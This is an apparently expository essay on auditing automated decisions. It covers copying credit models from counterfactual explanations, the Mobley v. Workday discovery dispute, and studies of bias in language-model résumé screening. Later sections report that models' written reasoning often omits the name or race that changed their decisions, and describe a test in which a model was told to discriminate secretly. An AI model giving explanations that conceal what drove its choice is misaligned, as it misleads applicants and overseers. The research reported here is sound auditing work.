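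Most people would find a change in one fact easier to understand, such as another 12.5 years at the same address. This reveals a point on the boundary but not the ratio of the weights. Otto and colleagues prove that one counterfactual reveals a linear yes-or-no model if the lender measures distance in the first way. If the lender minimises the sum of the changes, which leads to statements about a single fact, *p* + 1 counterfactuals are enough for a model with *p* inputs. A lender can also recommend a change with a safety margin, so that a small error does not undo the approval. The copyist then needs another *p* + 1 plain answers.

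More complicated models are vulnerable too. The review *SoK* (2026) describes an attack that used counterfactuals from 1,000 queries to copy a model trained on a standard census dataset. The copy agreed with the original about 93% of the time. Offering several different counterfactuals per person made copying even easier, although borrowers would find the choice useful. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) presents a method that exactly copies decision trees and models that combine many trees. It requires the nearest counterfactual within limits that the copyist sets, which real services rarely offer.

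Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, reached a different result for two popular explanation tools, SHAP (which calculates Shapley values) and LIME. Across six datasets and five kinds of model, knowing which inputs mattered most gave someone copying the model no consistent advantage over picking inputs at random.

The cut-off values in LIME's explanations, which divide an input such as age into ranges, did help. They raised the agreement between copy and original by up to 41 percentage points. But by default these values are the quartiles of the tool's background data, so a copyist with similar data can calculate them. For models with continuous inputs, the researchers' own attack used no explanations and did 7 points better than an earlier attack that used them.

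The attack assumed that whoever was copying the model had some realistic data, received probabilities from it and knew what kind of model to build. A credit bureau's business customer might meet all three conditions. If so, withholding a ranking of inputs from consumers would do little to protect the formula.

### Limits on queries

A company can make copying harder by limiting how many questions anyone may ask. Companies that sell language models hide the text of their models' reasoning for the same purpose. Limits on questions also hinder investigators. Someone who suspects that the invented bureau uses districts as a proxy for ethnicity would ideally learn the points for all 2,000 districts, which make up nearly the whole formula.

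She could test for bias with fewer queries, though. She could invent 50 people who are identical except for their district, and compare scores between the 25 districts with the largest share of minority residents and the 25 with the smallest. A limit of 100 queries would allow her test but prevent a complete copy. The same limit would not protect the 12-criteria table, which can be copied from only 49 totals. The more complicated the formula, the better a limit can protect it without blocking a test for bias.

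noyb has itself asked for query limits, on the public registers from which data brokers collect addresses. Those limits would protect people's personal data, while limits on scores protect a company's formula, so noyb is not contradicting itself. But a fixed number of queries cannot tell a data broker from a researcher in either case.

Limits on each person's requests do not prevent people from pooling their answers, because each participant has their own right of access. The European Commission's proposal on abusive requests could be a greater obstacle, because noyb said openly that it was collecting the answers for a study and a possible lawsuit.

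The risk of copying is a weak reason to refuse one person an explanation, especially one that mentions only a single change, but a better reason to control who may submit thousands of invented applications. A bureau could let an independent investigator submit them under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the differences between groups. The investigator would then not need to rely on volunteers.

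## Mobley v. Workday: seeking proof through a lawsuit

noyb's volunteers could ask only for their own data. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents, data and testimony from the other before trial, a process called discovery. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in San Francisco, is testing how far discovery helps people who suspect hiring software of discrimination. Derek Mobley sued in February 2023. By November 2026, according to Workday, the claimants' expert still had not analysed age, because the data they had obtained did not include it.

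### The claimants and the tools

Workday sells software that employers use to advertise jobs and handle applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 without success. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the claimants say could have served as a proxy for his race. Three more named plaintiffs have joined him, and between them the four allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability.

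The case concerns three tools. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from a job posting and an application, compares the two, and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Spotlight also rates how well an application fits a job's requirements. Fetch searches past applicants for people who might suit a new opening, so someone it passes over never receives a rejection. Spotlight and Fetch came from HiredScore, a company Workday acquired in 2024.

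The claimants allege that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing staff, which would lead it to favour applicants who resemble them. Workday disputes this and says its tools assess qualifications. It also says that each customer decides whether to switch the tools on and that the customer's recruiters decide whom to reject.

### From the first complaint to the November motions

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024, partly because it did not show that the discrimination laws covered a software supplier like Workday. According to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, an online history of the case, Lin dismissed the amended complaint's claims of intentional discrimination in July 2024 but let its disparate impact claims go ahead. She accepted that employers might have delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which would make it their agent. A tool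 that recommends some applicants and rejects others takes part in the decision, whereas the maker of a spreadsheet would not be liable if an employer used it to sort applicants by age.

In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). At that stage he only had to plausibly allege that the same policy had affected them all, and Judge Lin counted Workday's recommendation system as such a policy. In July she added applicants scored by HiredScore's features. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

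The claimants' own lawyers caused some of the delay. In January, Lin (2026) wrote of "troubling delays" and questioned whether the lawyers intended to invest what discovery required. Law360's news page on the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, quotes her as saying they seemed to have been "asleep at the wheel".

The claims nevertheless grew. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by the employment lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a ruling of 22 June 2026 that lets the plaintiffs use California's discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Lin struck out a new theory that Workday was also liable as an employer for using the challenged procedures in its own hiring. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under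 the federal age discrimination law. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that applicants cannot bring such claims, so Workday may raise the question again later.

In September the claimants asked Lin to certify nationwide classes. Workday opposed this on 10 November and filed a second motion to break up the age group, which would require its members to sue individually. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that two different companies built the three tools and trained them on different data, so the tools cannot be one policy. It also says there is "no evidence" that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

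Applicants could hardly supply that evidence themselves, because they cannot see which tools an employer has switched on. Workday acknowledged at a hearing in 2025 that it can see this. It also confirmed that it can look up the grade Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant, if the customer consents.

### What a hundred rejections can prove

Workday also argues that the claimants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the tools and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds because most applications fail anyway. The claimants cite testimony from a Workday witness that employers received more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. About 92% of applications therefore ended without an offer. If a tool cut older applicants' chances from 8% to 5%,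 most of their applications to both sets of employers would still end in rejection or silence.

Mobley's record is hard to interpret for the same reason. If he had an average chance of an offer each time, and the decisions were independent, about one applicant in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. If he mostly applied for competitive jobs and had a 2% chance each time, it would be about one in eight. People who keep getting rejected also send more applications, which makes long runs of rejections common among those who have sent 100. Lin relied on the number and timing of his rejections when she let the case proceed, but at that point he needed only a plausible allegation. To prove discrimination, the claimants need data on many applicants.

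### The discovery order of 29 May 2026

They asked for the data in three main requests, which Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler decided together. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains her reasoning.

The claimants first wanted the code, data and results of Workday's own bias tests. Workday invoked attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients for the purpose of legal advice. The claimants answered that the privilege covers communications, not facts, and that data scientists had written the code. According to HaystackID's *AI Governance*, they also argued that Workday's lawyers were giving business advice.

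Beeler agreed that a company cannot make a test privileged just by having lawyers order it. But Workday's in-house counsel had declared that its lawyers chose the data, that the purpose was legal advice, and that Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defence lawyers, explains that the choice of data mattered because Beeler followed an earlier decision from Georgia. Under that decision, raw data are not privileged, but a lawyer's selection and arrangement of them can be, because these may reveal the lawyer's thinking. For example, if a lawyer tests only data on applicants over 60 for sales jobs, an opponent can guess where the lawyer expected trouble.

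The claimants replied that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler disagreed, because Workday had mentioned only that the tests existed and had not relied on their results in court.

The second request was for the applicants' records. Workday stores them, but a party to a US lawsuit has to produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control". CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) quotes Workday's standard contract, under which the customer "owns all right, title and interest" to its content. The contract lets Workday disclose a customer's data under a court order, and the claimants argued that this amounted to control. Beeler ruled that control means a legal right to get the data on demand, which the claimants had not shown. The result is nearly circular. The contract permits disclosure under a court order, but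 the court will not order it because the contract gives Workday no right to the data without one. A year earlier, Lin had thought the same clause would probably allow Workday to use the data to find people who should hear about the case.

The claimants can instead subpoena the employers for the records, though some employers had already told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to work out a solution.

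The claimants won the third request. Workday must hand over its EEO-1 reports (annual counts of a company's staff by job category, race and sex) and its documents for the federal office that oversees government contractors. Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, so these papers may show whether it knew of disparities. The EEO-1 reports will not settle the age claim, because they give no ages and count employees but not rejected applicants.

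On 24 June Lin upheld the order as "well-reasoned". None of the order's refusals was based on a trade secret or on the difficulty of understanding a learned model. An analyst with the applicants' ages and marks could compare the two age groups without examining how Candidate Skills Match works.

### The argument over privilege

There is a good case for keeping the tests privileged. A company worried about bias in its software needs frank legal advice, which its lawyers cannot give without test results. If every bad result could become evidence against the company, it might test less or stop testing, and more bias would go uncorrected. The privilege also limits Workday's ability to cite the tests in its own defense. Houston Harbaugh warns employers that anyone who tells a court "we tested and found no bias" risks having to produce the data.

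The claimants lack the underlying facts as well as Workday's analysis of them. To repeat tests that Workday has already run, they would have to assemble records from hundreds of employers, each with its own lawyers. This makes the usual defense of the privilege, that an opponent remains free to collect the facts and do their own analysis, much less convincing here.

Privilege is also a stronger barrier than trade secrecy. A judge can order a company to show a trade secret to the other side's experts on condition that they keep it confidential. Attorney-client privilege, where it applies, protects material no matter how badly the other side needs it.

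The law firm Houston Harbaugh, like Maatman and his co-authors, already advises companies to put their lawyers in charge of bias tests from the start. A company can then announce that it tests for bias while keeping the results from outsiders. Tests that a law requires, such as the audits under New York City's hiring law, are harder to shield because they serve a regulatory purpose. I think the fear of discouraging tests is a fair reason to protect the lawyers' choices and conclusions, but not to withhold the raw application records from people who want to run their own tests.

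### Comparing selection rates

Suppose 2,000 people under 40 and 1,000 people aged 40 or over apply for jobs, and a tool marks 600 of the younger and 210 of the older applicants as good or strong. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the older group's rate is 0.7 times the younger group's. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but they cover race, sex and ethnic origin, not age.

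Courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. The tool gave a high mark to 27% of all applicants. If age made no difference, the gap between two groups of these sizes would typically be around

√(0.27 × 0.73 × (1/2,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.017,

or 1.7 percentage points. The actual gap is 9 points, more than five times as large, and chance would almost never produce it.

Even so, the same totals could come from a tool that treats both age groups alike:

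| | Under 40: applied | Under 40: high mark | 40 or over: applied | 40 or over: high mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 1,500 | 525 (35%) | 300 | 105 (35%) |
| Employer B | 500 | 75 (15%) | 700 | 105 (15%) |
| Total | 2,000 | 600 (30%) | 1,000 | 210 (21%) |

Here the whole gap arises because older people applied more often to employer B, where high marks are rare. To rule this out, the claimants need to know which job each person applied for, how old the person was and what mark the tool gave. Workday's customers control these records. Where an employer never asked for ages, Lin suggested that graduation years could stand in for them. Graduation years can help to detect age bias even though they might also help a model to produce it.

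The same records could separate the tool's effect from an employer's own preferences. Suppose an employer interviewed 20% of younger and 18% of older applicants before it started using the tool, and 20% and 12% afterwards. If nothing else changed, the tool widened the gap by six points. This comparison doesn't require access to the weights either, but the employer must have kept good records from both periods.

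CDF Labor Law notes that Beeler reminded the parties that even flawed statistics have "at least some probative value" in a disparate impact case.

### How the law can do without a trace

In a disparate impact claim, the claimants must show a significant disparity, identify the practice they are challenging, and show that the practice caused the disparity. No one has to explain what happened inside the model. If older applicants get fewer interviews because employers use the tool, it does not matter which weights were responsible.

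Claimants also do not have to prove individually that they would otherwise have been hired, at least if they want only an order to stop the practice. Lin held that it is enough that a discriminatory tool made them compete on unequal terms. This avoids the problem in the invented firm, where each rejected older applicant had a one in 18 chance of having lost an interview because of age. The problem returns when the court calculates damages, because an applicant's qualifications can then matter.

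Identifying the practice can be difficult when several factors influence a decision. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the US Supreme Court required workers to show which particular practice had caused a disparity. Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which allows a court to treat a whole decision process as one practice if claimants can demonstrate that its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". The employer must then prove that the whole process is related to the job and necessary for the business. This rule could help claimants challenge a neural network that combines hundreds of inputs, because its outputs cannot be traced to particular ones.

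The rule may help less against Workday. It belongs to Title VII, the law on race and sex discrimination in employment, and Congress did not add it to the age discrimination law. Customers can also switch the three tools on and off individually, so the tools look separable. The claimants could still apply the rule to the calculation inside a single tool.

Under EU law, an opaque pay system can shift the burden of proof to the employer. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage but added individual supplements based on factors such as flexibility, training and seniority. Employees could not see how the company calculated these supplements. In the grades at issue, men earned 6.85% more than women on average. In the *Danfoss* judgment (1989), the CJEU ruled that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less on average across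 a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. The women therefore did not have to find out which supplement caused the gap.

Someone who invokes *Danfoss* still needs figures for a group, and a rejected job applicant usually has none. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, applied twice for a software job at a German company, which rejected her both times without an interview. She asked whether it had hired someone else and on what grounds. In *Meister* (2012), the CJEU held that she had no right to this information, but that a national court may treat an employer's refusal to give any information as one of the facts that point to discrimination. The plaintiffs suing Workday are in a position more like Meister's, because they cannot yet show the court a gap in results by age.

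American law has a narrower counterpart. CDF Labor Law warns employers that if they fail to keep data on adverse impact, a claimant or an agency may be able to infer adverse impact from the missing records. This inference is useful against employers who must keep the data, but less useful against a supplier that says the data were never its own.

### Federal agencies withdraw

In 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination, supported Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss. It cited its own guidance on assessing the adverse impact of AI. That guidance was later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. In September 2025 the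 EEOC told its offices to close complaints based only on disparate impact.

The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, seven months before the health department did. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to stop recognising disparate impact under the law on credit discrimination.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still bring disparate impact claims under the employment laws. But they have lost the help of the EEOC, which can investigate employers and demand their records without first persuading a judge to let thousands of people sue as a group.

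Some states have moved in the opposite direction. An Illinois law, in force since January 2026, prohibits using AI in employment decisions where it has a discriminatory effect (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

### What applicants and borrowers can demand

In another lawsuit, job seekers are trying to give applicants access to their scores without having to prove bias. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, accuses the hiring software company Eightfold of creating profiles and scores without adequate disclosure. The job seekers rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law that covers reports on people's character and habits as well as their credit. If Eightfold's output counts as such a report, employers must give applicants a copy before rejecting them because of it, and applicants can dispute mistakes.

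That would help people like Glenn Rodríguez, who found the error on his COMPAS form too late, but it would not necessarily reveal how Eightfold calculates a score. The act lets a reporting agency omit "risk scores or predictors" when someone asks to see their file.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires American lenders that refuse an application to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. If a lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. But the official commentary on the rules says that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It may write "length of residence" without telling the applicant how many points she lost or how long she would have to stay at one address. SCHUFA's new points table at least shows German consumers the points.

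California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep the data from automated decision systems for four years, so future claimants are less likely to find that the records are gone. From 1 January 2027, the state's privacy regulations require a business that uses automated technology for important decisions such as hiring to tell a person, on request, about the outcome and the logic it applied to their data.

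The privacy rules contain two large exceptions. A business may leave trade secrets out of its answer without first showing them to a judge or regulator, whereas the CJEU requires that step. The rules also cover only technology that replaces human decision-making or comes close to it, so an employer whose recruiters genuinely review each application alongside the tool's score can argue that the rules do not apply.

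Since 1 October 2026, Mills reports, Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 (2026) has barred employers accused of discrimination from defending themselves by saying that they used an automated tool. The state's human rights commission may take evidence of anti-bias testing into account. An employer that wants credit for its tests will presumably have to disclose them, which gives it a reason not to withhold them under attorney-client privilege.

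From October 2027, employers in Connecticut will also have to disclose a tool's purpose, trade name, the kinds of data it uses and how it assesses people. Applicants will then know from the start which product rated them, which the 15,000 people in the Workday case are still trying to find out.

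## Language models that screen job applicants

The people suing Workday cannot compare older and younger applicants because they cannot get the records. With a language model, anyone who can send it résumés can create records to compare, by submitting the same résumé under different names and checking whether the answer changes. Researchers have run this test on many models and have often found that the name made a difference. The models' written explanations rarely mention the name, so some researchers have looked for race and sex in the models' internal calculations.

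### Changing only the name

The test is older than language models. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and reported in 2004 that résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The method suits language models even better, because a recruiter may notice the same résumé arriving twice, while a model that handles each request separately cannot compare the two.

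Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used 111 résumés from people in information technology. They made four versions of each, with a name and pronouns that suggested a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman or a White man. They prompted the model to screen candidates and answer yes or no on whether to interview each one, and included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another prohibited both favouring and penalising disadvantaged groups.

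Earlier studies had found that such instructions were enough to prevent bias, and with a short prompt the gaps were small. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include: the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture, copied from Meta's careers page. They left the instructions against bias unchanged. The table gives the gaps in interview rates in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Positive figures mean the model chose more Black than White candidates, or more women than men.

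| Model | Race gap, short prompt | Race gap, Meta's details | Sex gap, Meta's details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 6.8 |

These gaps are the reverse of the one Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page caused them, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted it. Descriptions of General Motors and of Palantir, for a job in Texas, also produced gaps in favour of Black candidates and women.

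An employer could not easily have predicted which wording would keep the race gap small. The instruction that forbade discrimination in either direction left Mistral with a gap of 4 points and Gemini with a gap of 11. Two of the other instructions left Mistral with gaps of about 15 and 14 points.

Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer reduced the race gap to 3.8 points for GPT-4o and 0.2 for Gemini. The researchers then told the models to accept only candidates in the top 10%, and the gaps rose to 4.6 and 7.2 points. When a model rejects nearly everyone, a gap of a few points can be a large relative difference. Under one of the instructions, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of the Black candidates and 6.3% of the White ones, a gap of about 6 points that made White candidates half as likely to get an interview.

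### Gaps that depend on the test

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real American job postings. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. None of the newer models significantly favoured White names, and nine of them significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

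That last result is encouraging but not conclusive. The prompt described each job only by employer, title, place and date, and Karvonen and Marks found large gaps only with longer descriptions.

A gap between groups also understates how often a name matters. Gao and colleagues set the models to always give the same answer to the same prompt, so if two otherwise identical applicants got different answers, the name was the reason. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. The gap between groups was only 3 points because most of these differences cancelled out. Some may have had nothing to do with race, since two White names might also have received different answers.

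Hiring statistics could not show which of the invented firm's older applicants had lost an interview because of their age. This kind of test can answer such a question for an individual, because someone with the same model and prompt can rerun that person's application under a different name and see whether the name decided the outcome.

The direction of the gap can depend on what the researcher asks the model to produce. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate a salary for each applicant, and all five gave the male versions estimates that were 1% to 3% higher on average. The male and female versions also differed in a few descriptive words, such as "decisive" and "empathetic". Where the researchers could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns alone, it accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap. A firm could therefore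 invite more women to interview and still offer them lower salaries.

The order in which a test lists candidates can also affect its results. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) found that when models ranked candidates in groups of four, being listed first had almost twice as large an effect as the largest demographic difference. A tester who always listed the White candidate first could mistake the effect of order for racial bias.

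### Reasons that leave out the name

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not show whether race influenced the decision. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of three models for references to race or sex in the settings where the gaps were statistically significant, and also had GPT-4o check it. Neither check found any such references.

In one setting, Claude Sonnet 4, which its maker had trained to reason at length, chose Black candidates and women 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision on 63 résumés changed when the name and pronouns changed, but its reasoning in those cases never referred to race or sex.

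One of those résumés belonged to a technician with about 20 years in the military. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, the model rated the candidate "interview-worthy despite some format issues", with skills that would transfer to a private company. When the name was Todd Baker, the model rejected the candidate, partly for an outdated résumé format and too little experience with modern technology companies. Both explanations sound reasonable, and either could have supported the opposite decision. If Baker had asked why he was rejected, the employer could have sent him the model's explanation in good faith.

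A single change like this could be due to chance, because chatbots usually pick their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently the next time. Chance does not explain a 10-point gap in one direction. The model also generates the reasoning text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the text lists everything that affected the answer.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for influences that models do not mention. A language model reads a few applications and proposes features that might matter, such as religion or a formal tone. The search adds each feature to some applications, removes it from others, and checks whether the decisions change. It reports a feature if the effect is statistically significant and the screening model's reasoning cites the feature in no more than 30% of the changed decisions.

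The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, by about 3 to 5 points, and their outputs usually did not mention this. One model, QwQ-32B, also favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job did not require it. In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 points higher for applicants from minority religions. In one example, the researchers changed only a sentence about religion, and the model treated the same level of debt as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable in the other.

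To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to discriminate secretly in 40 test cases, and the method caught 34. The method can only test features that the first language model generates. The researchers also warn that changing one feature may change others, which could affect the apparent direction of a bias.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race and sex in its reasoning unusually often. It cited one race-related feature in 67.5% of cases, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In one case, its reasoning described an applicant as "likely underrepresented minority based on name". In another, it mentioned a loan applicant's background and described it as irrelevant. Such remarks give investigators something to test, but neither their presence nor their absence proves whether race affected the decision.

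Models vary widely in how often their written reasoning mentions something that influenced their answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted misleading hints in exam questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on which of 12 models was tested. Earlier research had found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These hints were easy for a model to put into words, so models may acknowledge the influence of an applicant's name less often than these figures suggest.

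Reasoning text can still help predict bias, even if it does not report the cause. In *BIASTRACE*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) labelled patterns in the reasoning of two Qwen models and compared them with the models' answers. The questions were designed to elicit stereotypes, for example by asking which of two people used drugs when the text does not identify the person. The strongest predictor of a stereotyped answer was what they call overthinking, in which the reasoning repeatedly expresses doubt or returns to the same options more than three times. Openly stereotyped assumptions about a group were not a significant predictor overall, though they mattered more when the question lacked the information needed to answer it.

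Stereotyped answers made up 0.7% of the total, but 30% where the reasoning text combined overthinking with certain claims about a group. The researchers used these patterns to discard suspicious reasoning before taking a majority vote among several answers, which cut one model's rate of stereotyped answers from 12.4% to 7.4%. They do not claim that overthinking causes the bias, and a hard question might produce both. Someone who searches the text only for offensive language will miss many cases worth checking.

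### Finding and removing a direction

Karvonen and Marks also examined the internal computations of four models whose makers had published the weights. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations, which it recalculates at every layer. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in which these numbers can shift. For example, names that suggest two different groups shift the numbers in opposite directions.

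To find the direction for race, Karvonen and Marks fed each model pairs of invented scenarios that differed in the person's apparent race. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. They divided each number in the result by how much that number normally varies, and then scaled the whole list to length 1. Call this direction **u**, and the two group averages **r**₁ and **r**₂. The product **r**₁·**u** measures how far the first group's average lies along the direction. The midpoint between the groups is

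*b* = ½(**r**₁·**u** + **r**₂·**u**).

When the model later reads a résumé, the researchers replace each list of activations **v** with

**v**′ = **v** − (**v**·**u** − *b*)**u**.

This moves every candidate to the midpoint along the race direction and leaves the activations unchanged in all perpendicular directions. Suppose a list has only two numbers, the group averages are (3, 4) and (9, 12), and both numbers normally vary by the same amount. The direction is then (0.6, 0.8), the averages lie at 5 and 15 along it, and the midpoint is 10. A résumé with activations (10, 10) lies at 14, so subtracting 4 times the direction moves it to the midpoint, with activations (7.6, 6.8).

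The researchers did the same for sex and applied both changes to every token at every layer. They then repeated the résumé test with Meta's details. The table shows interview rates before and after the changes, and their effect on scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Model | White candidates | Black candidates | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% → 79.5% | 80.7% → 79.1% | −0.5 points |
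| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% → 86.5% | 85.1% → 86.9% | −1.1 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% → 66.9% | 58.6% → 67.1% | −3.7 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% → 33.2% | 45.5% → 32.7% | −0.1 points |

The race gap fell below one percentage point in all four models, but in different ways. Mistral's acceptance rate for Black candidates dropped to about the rate for White candidates. Gemma-3 12B accepted many more candidates from both groups, and both rates rose above where either had been before. Removing a preference for one group cannot by itself explain both increases, so the change must have affected something else in how the model judged résumés.

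Some gaps also remained that the averages don't show. Under one of the four instructions, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 3.6 points before the change and by 5.4 points after it.

### What the removal shows about cause

The experiment is better evidence of cause than the model's own explanation, because the gap nearly disappeared when the researchers changed something inside the model. Information along the race and sex directions must therefore have contributed to the gap. The experiment does not show which parts of the model used this information, but researchers can narrow that down by changing one component at a time.

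It is also uncertain whether the race direction represents only race, because it is calculated from names, which carry hints about education, income and citizenship too.

Karvonen and Marks tested this partly with a proxy. They took the names off the résumés and added membership of a college alumni network. Two of the colleges, Howard and Morehouse, are historically Black, and the other two, Georgetown and Emory, are mostly White. The models favoured the Black colleges by up to 7.6 points on average, and removing the directions brought the gap below 2.5. The directions came from scenarios that had nothing to do with colleges, which suggests that the models connect the colleges with race. (Derek Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse too, but these tests did not involve Workday's tools.)

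Deleting names from résumés may not stop a model from detecting race. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tests whether models can infer sex and ethnicity from the hobbies, volunteering, activities and languages on anonymised résumés. Removing a direction from the model's internal representations might deal with many such clues at once, but it could also remove information an employer has good reason to use.

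A direction in a model's activations can influence hiring decisions without producing a gap in hiring rates between demographic groups. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identifies a direction for expertise and finds that shifting activations along it changes hiring decisions, but it finds no significant difference in hiring rates between groups. To link a direction to a bias, researchers have to measure the gap with and without that direction, as Karvonen and Marks did.

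The removal does not explain why the models favoured Black candidates and women. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) points to the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Testing that explanation requires access to the model at different stages of its training.

### Tracing bias to single neurons

Other researchers look for bias in individual neurons, which are single numbers in the list of activations. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the neurons that feed the model's last step, where it chooses the next word. They raised each neuron from zero to its actual value in small steps and added up its effect on a measure of bias. They then held the neurons with the highest totals at a constant value.

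When choosing between "he" and "she" for people in various jobs, Llama-3.1 originally preferred the stereotyped pronoun by 25 percentage points. The two versions of the method reduced this to 5 points and 1 point. On StereoSet, where the model completes sentences about social groups, its preference for gender stereotypes fell only from 77% to about 69%, with 50% meaning no preference. The researchers also altered randomly chosen neurons 50 times, which generally reduced bias less than altering the ones they had selected. This makes it less likely that any disturbance of the same size would have worked.

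Examining the neurons in the last layer shows which ones influence the model's choice of words, but the association may have formed many layers earlier. Researchers can also look for a direction in the model's activations, which combines many neurons, and follow it through all the layers. Both methods work without retraining the model but require access to its activations.

Lin and colleagues point out that a model that answers at random shows hardly any bias. An older neuron method came close to this on Llama-3.2. It reduced the model's preference for gender stereotypes from 82% to 45%, but it also reduced its preference for meaningful sentences over nonsensical ones from 98% to 66%. Anyone who reports a smaller gap therefore also has to report how the model's general ability changed.

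### Reasoning as a commercial secret

Outsiders could not remove directions from GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, because their makers do not publish the weights. Often they cannot read the full reasoning either. Anthropic tells developers that the text they see is "never the raw chain of thought" but a summary, and many of its models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for it. The earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned the full text, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. AWS's *Extended thinking* explains that business customers who want the full reasoning of Claude 4 models through Amazon have to contact their account team.

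OpenAI makes the raw reasoning of its open-weight gpt-oss models available, but its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that the models OpenAI hosts "will not offer this feature for the time being". Documentation from Vercel, which gives developers access to many firms' models, mentions a reasoning-summary option for GPT-6 Astra.

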